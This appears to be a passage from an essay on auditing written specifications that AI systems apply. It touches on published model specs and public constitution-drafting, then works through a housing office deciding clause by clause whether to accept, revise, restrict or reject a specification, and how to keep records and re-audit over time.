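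OpenAI publishes its Model Spec and Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution, and both companies update them often, according to Xie and colleagues. OpenAI has also released prompts and software for measuring how well models follow the Model Spec. The prompts are grouped by the codes that mark its passages, though Xie and colleagues inferred this because the codes aren't officially documented. OpenAI notes that its deployed models may behave differently from what the Model Spec describes.

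Publishing a specification lets outsiders find faults in it. Xie and colleagues reported five confirmed contradictions in the Model Spec to its developers, who responded positively and began internal discussions. The search cost $11.12 per confirmed contradiction, so outsiders can repeat this kind of check on every new version, though it tests only for consistency.

In Anthropic's 2023 project Collective Constitutional AI, described by Klingefjord and colleagues, members of the public submitted principles on the online platform Polis and voted on one another's. Principles with broad support went into a constitution. Some were too vague to guide a model, such as the instruction to choose the response with the most good qualities. In a comparison by Klingefjord's team, participants rated Moral Graph Elicitation above this method on every question about legitimacy, but the team had designed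 Moral Graph Elicitation and ran both versions itself.

Someone auditing a developer's specification would want to know more than what the text says. For each clause, they would also want to know whether a person or a model drafted it, who reviewed it and against which cases, what objections the reviewers raised, and why the wording changed between versions.

### Deciding clause by clause

The housing office can accept a clause, revise it, restrict it to some cases or reject it. It should set the standard for each decision before seeing the results. For ordinary clauses, it might require that at least six of the seven officers endorse the clause, that the case tests reveal no fault, and that a lawyer finds no conflict with the law. A clause about people who have fled violence may need a stricter standard, such as finding no faults in 59 files, which would suggest that the fault rate is below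 5%.

| Clause | What the audit found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 71: refuse if someone else had authority to apply | Matches all 29 old files; no fault on new ones; all seven officers endorse it | Accept |
| 14: waive after a hospital stay | The 30 days run from the wrong date | Revise and test again |
| 57: treat a failed online form like lost post | Officers agree only where the applicant had no warning of the failure | Restrict to those cases |
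| 88: waive if a support worker wrote the covering letter | Predicts verdicts well, but officers say the letter was never the reason | Reject |
| 103: put need before place in the queue | Officers split 4–3, and the split remains when they decide again | Refer to an officer until the head of housing sets a policy |

Restricting a clause works only if the executor can recognise the cases it has to leave alone. For clause 57, the executor must be able to tell from the file whether the applicant saw an error message. If the website doesn't record these messages, an officer will have to look at every failed form.

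Rejecting a clause can also leave a gap. Suppose the office deletes clause 88 and runs the executor again on the 40 old files that contain a support worker's letter and in which officers waived the deadline. The executor still waives the deadline in 33, because other clauses cover the applicants' troubles. It refuses in the other seven, so the document is missing whatever reason the officers had for those waivers. Officers should write a clause that states this reason before the office permanently deletes clause 88.

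Suppose the office accepts 84 of the 120 clauses, revises 17, restricts 13 and rejects six. These decisions produce a new document that nobody has tested as a whole. The random test used 300 of last year's 600 or so late applications and the shared test used 60, which leaves about 240 for testing the new version. If it fails on them, the office shouldn't use it, even if the individual clauses looked good.

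Rejecting the whole specification also has a drawback, because the officers would go back to deciding without written rules. On the 4–3 files, an applicant's chances would again depend on which officer decided. An office that can't yet accept the whole specification might still use the 84 accepted clauses as guidance, with officers making every decision themselves.

### The record and the people who make it

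Two years later, an applicant who was refused a waiver under clause 57 appeals. Her adviser should be able to find a record of the exact wording in force when the waiver was refused, the executor's version and settings, and the reason for restricting the clause. The record should also show that no old file involved an online form, so the clause rests on officers' answers to invented cases. If one officer objected, the record should include her objection in her own words.

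The record also has to let another auditor repeat the work. It needs to include every blind verdict with its date, even those that officers later changed, and the method for choosing each set of cases. It should also list the planted errors and how many the officers caught, what AI assistants contributed, which clauses are policy choices (such as clause 103), and which checks nobody carried out. Applicants' medical details can stay in the original files, with only file numbers in the public version.

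Several roles in this process should be independent of each other. The company that supplied the specification shouldn't choose the test files or pay the auditor according to the result. The people who plant errors must not also review clauses, and the model that checks the text must come from a different developer than the model that wrote it. The head of housing may set policy, but someone else should certify whether a clause describes the officers' judgement, because she has an interest in finding that her officers agree with her.

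An office with seven officers can't keep all these roles separate by itself. It could exchange auditors with a neighbouring council, whose staff know the subject and have no stake in the outcome. If one person has to fill two roles, the office should record that.

### When to audit again

A new executor requires a new test even if the specification hasn't changed. The office can run the old and new executors on the same 300 files and review only the files on which they disagree. If they disagree on 18, the officers' stored blind verdicts show which executor did better on those files, and a few hours of reading will usually show why. The new executor's overall agreement rate is less informative, because it could stay at 88% while the errors shift to a different group of applicants.

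New kinds of case are easy to miss because an executor may return a confident verdict on a situation that no officer has considered. The office should track the share of files that no clause clearly covers and the share that fall outside the range of the old decisions. If either share rises from 2% to 6% after a factory closes, the auditor needs a fresh sample of those files but doesn't need to recheck the hospital clauses. If the law changes, the auditor should check every clause the change affects.

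The officers may also change. If three of the seven leave, the specification describes a group that no longer exists, and the new officers have not endorsed it. Those who stay may change their minds, which is hard to detect once they have learned the specification's answers by working with it every day. To keep some independent evidence, the office could choose 5% of late applications at random and have an officer decide them before she sees the executor's verdict. That is only 30 files a year, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so it would reveal only a large change. The office should therefore set a date, perhaps two years away, by which the officers must review the clauses again even if nothing seems to have gone wrong.
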